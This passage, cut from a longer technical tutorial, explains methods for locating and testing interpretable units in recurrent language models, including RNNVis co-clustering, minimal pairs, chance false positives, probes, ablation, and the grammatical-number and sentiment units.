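The second term is the loss of old content. Suppose a unit rises at nouns and has an average value of 0.8 just before "of", which often follows a noun. With a forget gate of 0.5 and an input gate of 0, the unit falls by 0.4 at "of" without storing anything new. The word "of" would then rank high on the unit's list because of the nouns before it.

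RNNVis adapts a method from *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017), which scores words by the change in state they cause. Murdoch and Szlam noted that this score ignores later forget gates, so a word can score highly even if the network erases its contribution two tokens later. Their corrected score multiplies each contribution by all the forget gates that follow. They extracted high-scoring phrases and used them as simple rules to answer questions about films. The rules were right 74.3 percent of the time with the corrected score and 69.4 percent without the correction, while the LSTM itself reached 80.1 percent. RNNVis doesn't make this correction, so its rankings show which words change a unit but not whether the change lasts.

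### Grouping words and units together

RNNVis reduces the millions of word-unit pairs to a handful of groups by co-clustering, which groups words and units at the same time. It treats the words and units as two sides of a network diagram that links every word to every unit, with each link weighted by the unit's expected response to the word.

The algorithm, spectral co-clustering, comes from a 2001 paper by Dhillon on grouping documents with words. It starts from a matrix $A$ with a row for each word and a column for each unit, and rescales it:

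$$A_n = D_1^{-1/2} A\, D_2^{-1/2}$$

Here $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices that contain the row sums and column sums of $A$. The rescaling keeps a few words or units with strong responses everywhere from dominating the result. The leading singular vectors of $A_n$ then give each word and unit a position in the same low-dimensional space, where words lie close to the units they affect most. K-means clustering divides these points into as many groups as the user requests. The square roots require positive sums, so a program must first convert negative responses, for example by taking absolute values.

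The table shows made-up expected responses for four words and four units.

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| would | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| for | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| could | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With absolute values, "with" and "for" group naturally with units 1 and 3, and "would" and "could" with units 2 and 4. RNNVis draws each group of words as a word cloud and each group of units as a "memory chip" made of small squares. The thickness of the link between a word cloud and a memory chip depends on the average response over all their word-unit pairs, and the link's colour shows the sign of that average.

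This average can hide a strong relationship between words and units because positive and negative responses cancel. The average is 0.55 for "would", "could" and units 2 and 4, but exactly 0 for "with", "for" and units 1 and 3, so the display would show no link between these prepositions and the units that respond to them most. Clicking on a word avoids the problem because the tool then colours every unit by its own response to that word.

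### Following a sentence through the clusters

For sentences, RNNVis summarises each cluster of units at each word with three measures. The aggregate information is the sum of the cluster's positive values and, separately, the sum of its negative values. For a cluster $H_i$,

$$\alpha_{i+}^{(t)} = \sum_{k \in H_i,\; h_{t,k} > 0} h_{t,k}, \qquad \alpha_{i-}^{(t)} = \sum_{k \in H_i,\; h_{t,k} < 0} h_{t,k}$$

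The updated information is the change in these two sums since the previous word:

$$\delta_i^{(t)} = \left(\alpha_{i+}^{(t)} - \alpha_{i+}^{(t-1)},\; \alpha_{i-}^{(t)} - \alpha_{i-}^{(t-1)}\right)$$

The preserved information measures how much of the old content is still there:

$$\beta_i^{(t)} = \sum_{k \in H_i} |h_{t-1,k}| \, \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{h_{t,k}}{h_{t-1,k}}\right)\right)$$

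Suppose a cluster contains three units with these made-up values:

| Unit | Before the word | After the word | Preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The aggregate information changes from (0.8, −0.4) to (1.1, 0), so the updated information is (0.3, 0.4). Unit 2 preserves nothing because its sign changed, and unit 3 preserves only the 0.2 it already had. The total preserved is 0.7, or 64 percent of the cluster's current content.

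RNNVis shows these measures as a small bar chart, or glyph, for each word in the sentence. Each cluster has a bar that extends above and below a zero line. The bar's coloured ends show the update, and a marker above it shows the preserved share. The marker can show changes that the bar does not. If one unit falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while another rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the aggregate stays at 1.0 and the updated information is zero, but the cluster has preserved only 0.4.

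### Comparing words

Ming and colleagues tried the tool on five language models trained on the Penn Treebank, each with two layers.

| Model | Units per layer | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 200 | 115.7 |
| Medium LSTM | 600 | 93.5 |
| Large LSTM | 1,500 | 88.0 |
| Simple recurrent network | 600 | 119.9 |
| GRU | 600 | 116.4 |

The last layer of the small LSTM was divided into ten clusters. One word cloud contained prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another contained modal verbs such as "would" and "could". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns, though many of the pronouns, such as "her" and "its", also specify the noun that follows. Units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs, and such opposite responses can cancel out in the links between clusters.

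The user can select two or three words and overlay the units' responses to them. A dark band covers the middle half of each unit's responses, and a lighter band runs from the 9th to the 91st percentile. In this view, the medium LSTM responds similarly to "he" and "she" but differently to "for".

Ming and colleagues also trained LSTMs on about a million words of Shakespeare. The version with 512 units per layer grouped "hath", "dost" and "art" with "have", "do" and "are". It responded differently to "thou" and "you", which a literature expert attributed to "thou" being singular and informal and "you" being plural and formal.

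Ming and colleagues argue that such similarities come from the way the network updates its state and not from the word embeddings alone. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the network computes each update from the word's embedding, so words with similar embeddings will tend to cause similar changes. Clustering the words by their embeddings and comparing the two groupings would show what the recurrent layers add.

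### Comparing models

RNNVis can also show two models side by side. Ming and colleagues used this view to compare the simple recurrent network with the medium LSTM on the sentence "The company said it planned to offer a number of common shares in exchange". The simple network changed its state more at each word, and its responses to "offer" varied more across occurrences. Ming and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's smaller updates may help it remember longer. This is consistent with what its gates allow, although the display compares the simple network's hidden states with the LSTM's cell states.

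Ming and colleagues' comparison with the GRU is less convincing. The GRU's responses were closer in shape and range to the LSTM's, and they suggest this may explain why GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly. But in their own results, the GRU's perplexity was 116.4, close to the simple network's 119.9 and far from the 93.5 of the LSTM with the same number of units.

### Comparing sentences

The second case study used a single-layer GRU with 50 units to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Ming and colleagues trained and tested it on 20,000 short reviews, and it reached 88.6 percent accuracy on the test set. With two clusters, one word cloud contained negative words such as "never" and "not", and the other contained positive words such as "love" and "awesome".

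They then compared the two sentences about restaurant food and unhelpful staff, whose clauses come in opposite orders. The cluster associated with negative words changed much more at "though" when the praise for the food came first. They concluded that the GRU had learned to treat the same word differently depending on its context.

The different responses could have a simpler cause. A GRU's update gate $z$ mixes the old value with a candidate $\tilde{h}$, so each unit changes by

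$$\Delta h_{t,k} = z_{t,k}\,(\tilde{h}_{t,k} - h_{t-1,k})$$

With a gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0, a unit at 0.8 falls by 0.4, while a unit at −0.4 rises by 0.2. The hidden state could therefore change by different amounts at "though" in the two sentences just because it starts from different values, even if the network processes the word identically. Comparing the gates and candidates at "though" would distinguish this from a difference in processing.

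The word clouds also helped find a problem in the training data. Strongly negative words such as "worst" and "bad" occurred in the reviews but were missing from the display, because positive reviews outnumbered negative ones by about three to one. Ming and colleagues balanced the data and retrained the model, after which those words appeared and test accuracy rose to 91.9 percent. They don't report separate accuracies for positive and negative reviews, which would have tested the diagnosis more directly.

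The experts in the case studies were two co-authors of the paper who had helped design RNNVis. For a more independent opinion, Ming and colleagues interviewed two other machine-learning researchers and two graduate students. After a demonstration, all four explored the two sentiment models and correctly guessed which was more accurate, a result that random guessing would produce one time in 16. One interviewee said the tool would help with debugging, while another initially mistook the clusters for separate layers of the network. The interviews suggest that people can learn to read the display, but the guessing task didn't require anyone to identify what a particular unit does.

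### Whole words in a character-level network

RNNVis can also rank characters, but an average response to the letter "e" doesn't help much in understanding how a network handles words. In *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models* (2018), Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues instead looked at the state after the space following each word, when the network predicts the next word's first letter. They trained an LSTM with three layers of 512 units on *War and Peace* and recorded the third layer's hidden state and output gates.

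They clustered the states at spaces and line breaks with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and leaves outliers unassigned. One of the 70 clusters of hidden states contained only past-tense verbs, such as "asked" and "replied". Another contained 89.9 percent of the modal verbs, along with "just" and "still", perhaps because these are spelled like "must" and "will". A third contained the possessive "'s" but not the "'s" in "it's". However, 71 percent of the clusters from hidden states and output gates either contained only one or two different words or depended on the preceding punctuation. Many of these therefore show little more than which word the network had just read.

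Hiebert and colleagues also made a vector for each of 15,750 words by averaging the hidden state at the space after each occurrence of the word. The vectors for "loved" and "liked" were close, as were those for "soldier" and "officer". Unlike the expected response, this method averages the state itself, which still contains information from earlier words, but most of that information averages out over many occurrences.

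When a word occurs only once, its average response comes from a single context, so the effects of that context don't average out. "Deck" appears once in the novel, as a verb, and its nearest neighbours were "delve", "dwell", "descry", "deny" and "decide". Hiebert and colleagues infer that the network identified it as a verb from its context, such as the preceding "do not". That is plausible, but the vector may then describe the position after "do not" as much as the word itself, and the neighbours also share its first letter. Putting a different word in the same place would show how much the context contributes.

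A closer equivalent of the expected response would be the state after the space following the word minus the state just before its first letter, averaged over all occurrences of the word. For each occurrence, this difference is the sum of the changes at the individual characters.

### What the average hides

An average response can miss a unit whose response to a word depends on context. Consider a unit that tracks quotations in a text with straight quotation marks, where the same character opens and closes a quotation. The unit rises by 1 at an opening mark and falls by 1 at a closing mark. Half the marks are of each kind, so its expected response to the quotation mark is

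$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$$

If the unit's value doesn't change at other characters, its expected response to them is also zero. A tool that ranks units by expected response would therefore miss this unit, even though it is one of the easiest to interpret in a coloured passage. A unit that tracks nesting depth would still have a clear expected response to brackets, because opening and closing brackets are different characters.

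Grammatical agreement causes a related problem. Lakretz and colleagues found that the two long-distance number units in their network store the subject's number and then keep their input gates nearly closed to later nouns. The activity of another unit, 1150, stays positive from the subject to the verb, which pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. The network also has at least ten short-range units that follow the number of the most recent noun.

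The table uses made-up values for one unit of each type. "Cars" occurs 1,000 times, 200 of them as the subject. The last column compares the units just before the verb in "The cars near the gate are" and "The car near the gate is".

| Unit | Change at "cars" as subject | Change at "cars" elsewhere | Expected response to "cars" | Difference before the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
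| Short-range | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Ranking by expected response puts the short-range unit first, although just before the verb it encodes only whether "gate" is singular or plural. If "cars" were the subject in only 20 of the 1,000 cases, the long-distance unit's expected response would shrink to −0.02.

RNNVis's bands can sometimes reveal the problem. When "cars" is the subject 20 percent of the time, the dark band for the long-distance unit lies at zero, but the lighter band extends to −1.0. When it is the subject 2 percent of the time, both bands lie at zero. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast*, compare whole distributions instead of averages. Their tool shows how a unit's values differ when an input, such as wind speed, falls in different ranges. This approach would show two peaks in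 the changes in the quotation unit, at +1 and −1, making it clear that the unit responds. The user would still have to work out which contexts produce each peak.

The loss of context matters more for some tasks than for others. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words in Yelp reviews, and a GRU's accuracy fell by only about 4 percent. Most of the sentiment is in the words themselves, so averages are a reasonable guide for this task. They also found that "not" weakened or even reversed the effect of the positive and negative words after it on the prediction, while "extremely" strengthened it. Both modifiers' influence faded within five to ten tokens. An average response to "good" combines contexts as different as "not good" and "extremely good".

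Scoring each word separately has the same limitation within a single sentence. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) gives the example "used to be my favorite", which is negative although "favorite" is strongly positive. Four earlier methods, including one based on Murdoch and Szlam's corrected score, rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. The paper's method, contextual decomposition, splits the LSTM's state at every step into a part that comes only from a chosen phrase and a part that involves other words. It rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

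### Matching the contexts

For a feature that depends on a word's role in the sentence, a better ranking compares states in matched contexts. With $n$ minimal pairs, the score for unit $k$ is

$$d_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p=1}^{n} \left(c_k^{A_p} - c_k^{B_p}\right)$$

where $A_p$ and $B_p$ are the two versions of pair $p$ and the user takes both states at the same position. This gives the last column of the table about "cars", where the long-distance unit ranks first. The disadvantage is that the user has to choose a feature and write the pairs in advance. Expected responses need only a corpus, so they remain useful for an initial overview and for properties that a word has almost everywhere, such as being a preposition.

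Researchers now use matched comparisons to rank units in much larger models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven Transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each pairing a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. They took the absolute value of every unit at the last token, ranked the units with a t-test between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and kept the top 1 percent.

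The ranking was fairly stable. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ranked the units separately on each half of the pairs, the two lists shared 63 to 95 percent of their units, depending on the phenomenon. When they randomly assigned labels to grammatical sentences, the overlap was about 1 percent. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percent, compared with 1.68 percent for random units. The effect ranged from 0.76 percent in DeepSeek's model to 20.91 percent in Gemma.

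Anyone adapting this method to compare singular with plural subjects should leave out the absolute values. A unit that stores singular as −0.7 and plural as 0.7 has the same magnitude for both, so a test on magnitudes would find no difference. The t-test that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used also treats the two groups as independent. A paired test, which uses the difference between the two versions of each sentence, would remove the variation they share and could detect smaller differences with the same number of sentences.

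## Testing whether the located units carry the feature

A side-by-side display shows the user a candidate unit whose activation correlates with a feature. For example, unit 312 might have a higher activation after a plural subject than after a singular one in every pair of sentences so far. With 650 units to choose from, this could be luck. Even if the response is real, something other than grammatical number might cause it, and the network might not use the unit to predict the verb.

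The easiest check is to try new minimal pairs, followed by a count over labelled text. Probes can then measure how much of the information is in the unit and how much is elsewhere. To find out whether the network uses the unit, the user has to remove it or set it to a chosen value.

### How many units agree by chance

Suppose a user records $n$ minimal pairs and looks for units that differ in the same direction in all of them. If a unit has no real response to the feature, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that all $n$ are positive is $2^{-n}$, and the chance that all are negative is the same. Among 650 such units, the expected number that look perfect is

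$$650 \times 2^{1-n}$$

| Pairs | Expected number of false candidates |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 0.04 |

With five pairs, then, a user should expect about 41 perfect-looking units even if the network doesn't represent the feature at all.

The formula assumes that positive and negative differences are equally likely and that the pairs are independent. Reusing nouns breaks independence, because a unit that happens to be higher for "keys" than for "key" will probably be higher in every pair built on that noun. In the worst case, fifteen pairs made from three nouns count as only three independent pairs, and the expected number of false candidates is about 160. The first assumption fails if plural nouns differ from singular ones in some other way, such as being rarer in the training text, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't fix that.

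The expected number of false candidates holds even if the units are not independent. If they are correlated, however, false candidates appear in groups, so one set of sentences might produce none and another might produce dozens.

New pairs provide a strong test because the user has already chosen the unit and the direction. If a user tests one of the 41 units on five new pairs, a unit with no real effect has a 1 in 32 chance of passing. Testing all 41 on the same five pairs would leave an average of about 1.3 units passing by chance, the same as using ten pairs from the start.

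Requiring a unit to go the same way in every pair can also eliminate real units. A unit that goes the right way in 90 percent of pairs has only a 21 percent chance of doing so in all fifteen. A user could write 30 pairs and accept any unit that goes the same way in at least 26. This still gives about 0.04 expected false candidates, but it keeps the real unit 82 percent of the time. Searching 1,300 units instead of 650, or several tokens instead of one, raises the expected number of false candidates proportionally.

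*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a well-known warning about such searches, a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because the researchers tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the demonstration on BERT, a Transformer, with entirely random weights. At the usual 5 percent significance level, some activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, but these results disappear after a correction for multiple tests. Without a correction, testing 650 units with no real effect would give about 33 significant results at that level.

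### Hits and false alarms in labelled text

A labelled corpus shows what else turns a unit on. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 tokens, of which 10,000 are inside quotation marks, and a candidate quotation unit gives these made-up counts:

| | Unit on | Unit off |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a quotation | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Outside | 9,000 | 81,000 |

The unit is on for 90 percent of the quoted tokens and only 10 percent of the others, but half the tokens that turn it on are outside quotations because there is much more unquoted text. A coloured passage from a page full of dialogue wouldn't show this.

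These counts depend on the threshold for "on". The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't need a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen token with the feature has a higher activation than a randomly chosen token without it. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. A value of 0 also means perfect separation, but with lower activations on the tokens that have the feature.

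Tokens from the same quotation are not independent observations, since a unit that is on for one of them will usually be on for the rest. If 10,000 quoted tokens come from 400 quotations, the effective sample size is closer to 400 than to 10,000.

Descriptions of units can fail this kind of test badly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked descriptions that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, a Transformer. They tested whether each neuron was active on all inputs that fitted its description and only on those. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no causal effect on the concepts described.

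### One unit against the whole state

Probes can measure how much of the information about a feature a single unit holds. One probe is trained on the unit alone, one on the whole state, and one on the state without the unit. If the single-unit probe does nearly as well as the whole-state probe, the unit is a good summary of the feature. If the probe without the unit also does nearly as well, the unit is still a good summary, but the same information is available elsewhere in the state.

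The whole-state probe has 650 inputs, so it can fit chance patterns in the training data if trained on only a few hundred sentences. All the probes need testing on new sentences, preferably with new nouns, because otherwise a probe can memorise which words are plural.

High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The evidence for use is slightly stronger when probes fail on the same sentences as the network. The accuracy of Giulianelli and colleagues' second-layer probe on the cell state dropped from 91 to 65 percent when the network chose the wrong verb form. It was below chance at the tokens just after an intervening noun of the opposite number. Their separate probes for each token also did worse on these sentences at the subject, before the intervening noun appeared, so part of the error seems to begin with how the network stores the subject.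 This is still a correlation, since something else about difficult sentences could cause both the probe and the network to fail.

### Removing the unit or setting its value

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero, to test what the network can no longer do without it. But if a unit's activation normally stays near 0.8, setting it to zero gives the rest of the network an input that rarely occurs, which may cause errors unrelated to the feature. Setting it to the unit's average instead avoids this.

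Setting an LSTM unit's hidden state to zero at one token leaves its cell state intact, so the information can return at the next token. To remove the memory, the user has to change the cell state as well or ablate the hidden state at every token.

Removing any unit may do some damage, so the result of removing the located units needs to be compared with the result of removing random ones. For a group of ten units, the control is many random groups of ten. If most of the layer does little, the random groups will consist mainly of unimportant units, and the test will be fairly easy to pass. Choosing control units that are about as active as the located ones makes it harder.

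Setting a unit to a chosen value tests a more specific prediction. If a unit stores whether the subject is singular or plural, then setting it to its usual value for plural subjects after the network reads "The key" should make "are" more likely than "is". The value should lie within the unit's recorded range, and the same change in other units should not have the same effect. Giulianelli and colleagues did something similar with the whole state. They used their trained probes to alter it after the network had read the subject, and report a large increase in the network's accuracy on the verb.

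### How two units carry grammatical number

Lakretz and colleagues' work on grammatical number is the best example of combining aligned recordings with causal tests. They studied an LSTM that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia text, without special training on agreement. Their seven sentence templates ranged from "the boy greets the guy" to "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy". The network got a sentence right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

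The first step was ablation, which meant setting each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeating the tests. Only zeroing one of the two long-distance number units consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the difficult sentences, those with an intervening noun or name that differed in number from the subject. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "small" means a reduction of less than 10 percent.

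| Test sentences | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | 100 | small | small |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | small |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | small |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | small | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | small |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | small | 54.0 |
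| natural sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9 | 75.3 | small |

In the last row, removing the singular unit had no large effect on natural sentences, which mix many structures. The templates were necessary because a test on this corpus alone would have missed the unit's effect.

Lakretz and colleagues then plotted the average gates and cell states at each word, with a separate line for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They had worked out in advance what a unit would need to do to remember the number of a singular subject:

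1. At the subject, the forget gate closes to clear the old content, and the input gate opens if the subject is singular.
2. Between the subject and the verb, the input gate stays closed and the forget gate stays open, so that the second noun cannot change the stored value.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens.

The recorded traces followed this plan closely, and the plural unit did the same for plural subjects. The one exception was that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

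The weights to the output layer are also consistent with these units carrying number. Unit 988 stores a singular subject as a cell-state value below −1 and has negative weights to singular verb forms, so multiplying the two raises the scores of those forms. The weights to singular and plural verbs are clearly separated for both number units, but not for the two arbitrary units that Lakretz and colleagues plotted for comparison.

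Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range units in the second layer whose output weights separated singular from plural verbs. These units could also supply the verb's number when the verb directly followed the subject. Removing all ten at once lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units, a comparison repeated with 1,000 random groups. A probe trained at the subject on all the units except the two long-distance ones was wrong every time around an intervening noun of the opposite number, with an AUC of zero.

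The two mechanisms may also compete. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that when the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units still nearly always held the right grammatical number, so the short-range units may have outweighed them. They based this on inspection and didn't measure it.

### What opens and closes the gates

The two number units need a signal for when to hold their values, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They trained a linear model to predict how many phrases were open at each word, and it explained 85 percent of the variation in that number on new sentences. They then removed all the units with unusually large weights at once. This reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size did, though the result was only marginally significant for sentences like "the boys near the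 car greet."

One of these was unit 1150, which signals the number units to hold their contents until the verb. Its activity dropped only after the main verb, even when a relative clause put another verb before it, so the unit wasn't simply responding to the next verb. Its connections to the number units' forget gates were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean of all incoming connections, and its connections to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below it.

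The causal evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units, 776 and 988. If unit 1150 alone controlled their gates, removing it should have done as much damage as removing them, but only the number units stood out in the single-unit ablations. Other units may help control the gates. The trace and the weights support a convincing description of what unit 1150 does, but they don't show that the network depends on it.

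### The same mechanism in twenty Italian networks

Results from one network could be an accident of its training. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the ablations on an existing Italian LSTM and 19 others that they trained with different random starting weights. They ranked the units in each network by how much removing each one alone hurt performance, then removed the top unit, the top two and so on.

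For a plural subject followed by a singular noun, every network fell to chance after losing at most three units, and average accuracy reached chance after two. Removing more units took accuracy below chance, because the networks then chose the singular verb most of the time. An ablated network may therefore have a default answer rather than guess at random, so accuracy has to be reported separately for singular and plural subjects.

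In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit stored the subject's grammatical number until the verb, with the same gate pattern as in English. Seven of these networks used positive values for one number and negative values for the other, instead of separate singular and plural units. The networks also had a few units that carried grammatical gender to a distant adjective. Removing three of them brought gender agreement close to chance.

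The Italian study also used the mechanism to predict a new failure. If only a few units can store a noun's grammatical number over a long distance, they should be unable to store the number of two nouns at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the units are already storing the number of "boy" when the network reads "farmer". The network should therefore have trouble with "watches" but not with "knows". Lakretz and colleagues confirmed this, and found that the network's accuracy on the embedded verb fell below chance while people's stayed above it. This supports their account of the units, because a wrong account probably wouldn't have predicted which verb would fail.

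### The sentiment unit

One well-known unit in a recurrent language model tracks whether a review is positive or negative. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*) spent about a month training a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read the text one byte at a time and learned only to predict the next byte.

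They found the unit with a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict each review's sentiment from the model's final cell state, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. One unit stood out when they inspected each unit's contribution. On IMDB film reviews, the distribution of its final values had two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30 percent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

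Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. The samples they printed for 1 praise pants and hammocks, and those for −1 complain of broken or useless products. Some of the negative samples also contain positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The experiment is good evidence that the unit can influence the text, but weaker evidence about how reliable or unusual that influence is, because they did not score a large set of samples or try the same change on other units.

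### What the sentiment unit leaves out

The 0.58-point gap between one unit and all units shows that the other units add little to what that one provides. Radford and colleagues took the gap to suggest that almost all the network's information about sentiment was in that unit, but this doesn't follow, because the other units could hold much of the same information.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) ran the missing comparison on four sets of reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent.

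| Classifier uses | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowers the score by less than one point on every dataset except the first, where the score rises slightly. The rest of the network therefore contains almost all the information a classifier needs. The gap in scores between the unit alone and the full state is also larger on the shorter reviews than on IMDB, which Radford and colleagues used for their main comparison.

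Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units and trained a classifier on each, using the first dataset. Most of these classifiers did better than the sentiment unit alone, which shows that sentiment information is spread widely through the state. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a classifier with 100 numbers can combine many weak signals. A single unit that nearly matches 100 others is still unusual, although they also found some other individual units that rivalled it.

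They removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs. The language model still ran with all its units, so their result doesn't show whether the model needs the sentiment unit to write a review. The steering experiment addresses that question. The two findings are compatible because a model can encode sentiment in hundreds of units and still respond strongly when someone changes one of them.

They also tested what the final state represents by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review. On the first dataset, accuracy with all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, roughly what a classifier would get by calling nearly everything positive. One added word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten brought accuracy down to 50.30 percent. In most of these tests, accuracy barely changed for a classifier that used the average state over the whole review. The final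 state thus seems to track recent sentiment rather than the sentiment of the whole review. Radford and colleagues had described the unit as an estimate of local sentiment.

### Units with several meanings

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. For example, a unit that has high values both inside quotations and in lists of prices will pass any number of minimal-pair tests for quotation marks, because it does respond to them. The prices will appear only as false alarms in the labelled corpus, so the user should read a random sample of the false alarms instead of just counting them. Ablating the unit will also damage predictions in price lists, so an ablation study should measure performance on unrelated text as well as on the feature.

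Superposition is one cause of units with mixed meanings, but the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that they can also occur without it. For example, suppose a plural subject changes two units by (1, 1) and a quotation changes them by (1, −1). There is no superposition, because there are two features and two dimensions, but each unit responds to both features. Half the sum of the units' changes recovers the plural feature, and half their difference recovers the quotation feature.

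In such cases, the right object to test is a direction in the state instead of a unit. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, its activation is $v \cdot h$, and ablating it replaces $h$ with

$$h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

A fitted direction needs the same checks as a single unit, but the selection problem is worse. Choosing a unit means picking one of 650, whereas fitting a direction adjusts 650 numbers to the data, so results on the sentences used for fitting are very weak evidence. According to *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a single direction captures most of the sentiment feature across a range of later language models, and intervening on that direction affects their behaviour.

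### When ablation shows nothing

A unit can carry a feature and affect the prediction even though removing it leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose two units each add 2 to the score of the correct verb, while the rest of the network scores the wrong verb 1 higher. Removing either unit reduces the correct verb's lead from 3 to 1, so the prediction is still correct.

| Units removed | Lead of the correct verb | Correct? |
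|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Yes |
| First | 1 | Yes |
| Second | 1 | Yes |
| Both | −1 | No |

Removing one unit at a time and counting correct answers would miss the effect of either unit, which shows immediately in the scores. The Italian study therefore also calculated the correct verb form's share of the two forms' combined probability, which can fall long before the answer changes.

Other parts of a network can also take over after an ablation, which researchers call the hydra effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. The paper suggests addressing it with richer and more targeted interventions.

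The next step is to remove groups of units, but 650 units form 210,925 pairs and far more larger groups. Ranking units by their individual effects, as in the Italian study, only partly solves this problem, because units that fully compensate for each other will all rank low. For example, no single short-range number unit in English was essential, and Lakretz and colleagues could test these units together only because they had already identified them from their output weights. A negative result from single-unit ablation should therefore count for much less than a positive one.

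### Controls from untrained networks

A method that finds meaningful units should find fewer in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called latents, using only a few at a time. Researchers often use one when single units have mixed meanings.

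The experiments used Transformers with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, both trained and with randomised weights. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, one language model wrote a description from examples and then used it to judge which marked tokens really activated the latent. The scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions of the largest model, and differed more in smaller models. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it occurred.

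That control suggests that random networks did so well because they pass on each token's identity, which lets an autoencoder find easily described latents for particular words. In later layers, latents from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas those from randomised networks still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues allow that autoencoders may learn more from trained models, but argue that a high average score doesn't show this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests randomness in the autoencoder instead of the model. An autoencoder whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one.

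For a recurrent language model, the equivalent control is to build several networks with the same architecture and random weights, record the same sentences, and repeat the entire search in each. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for comparing the results. If $T$ is the best unit's score in the trained network and $T_b$ is the best unit's score in untrained network $b$, then with $B$ untrained networks

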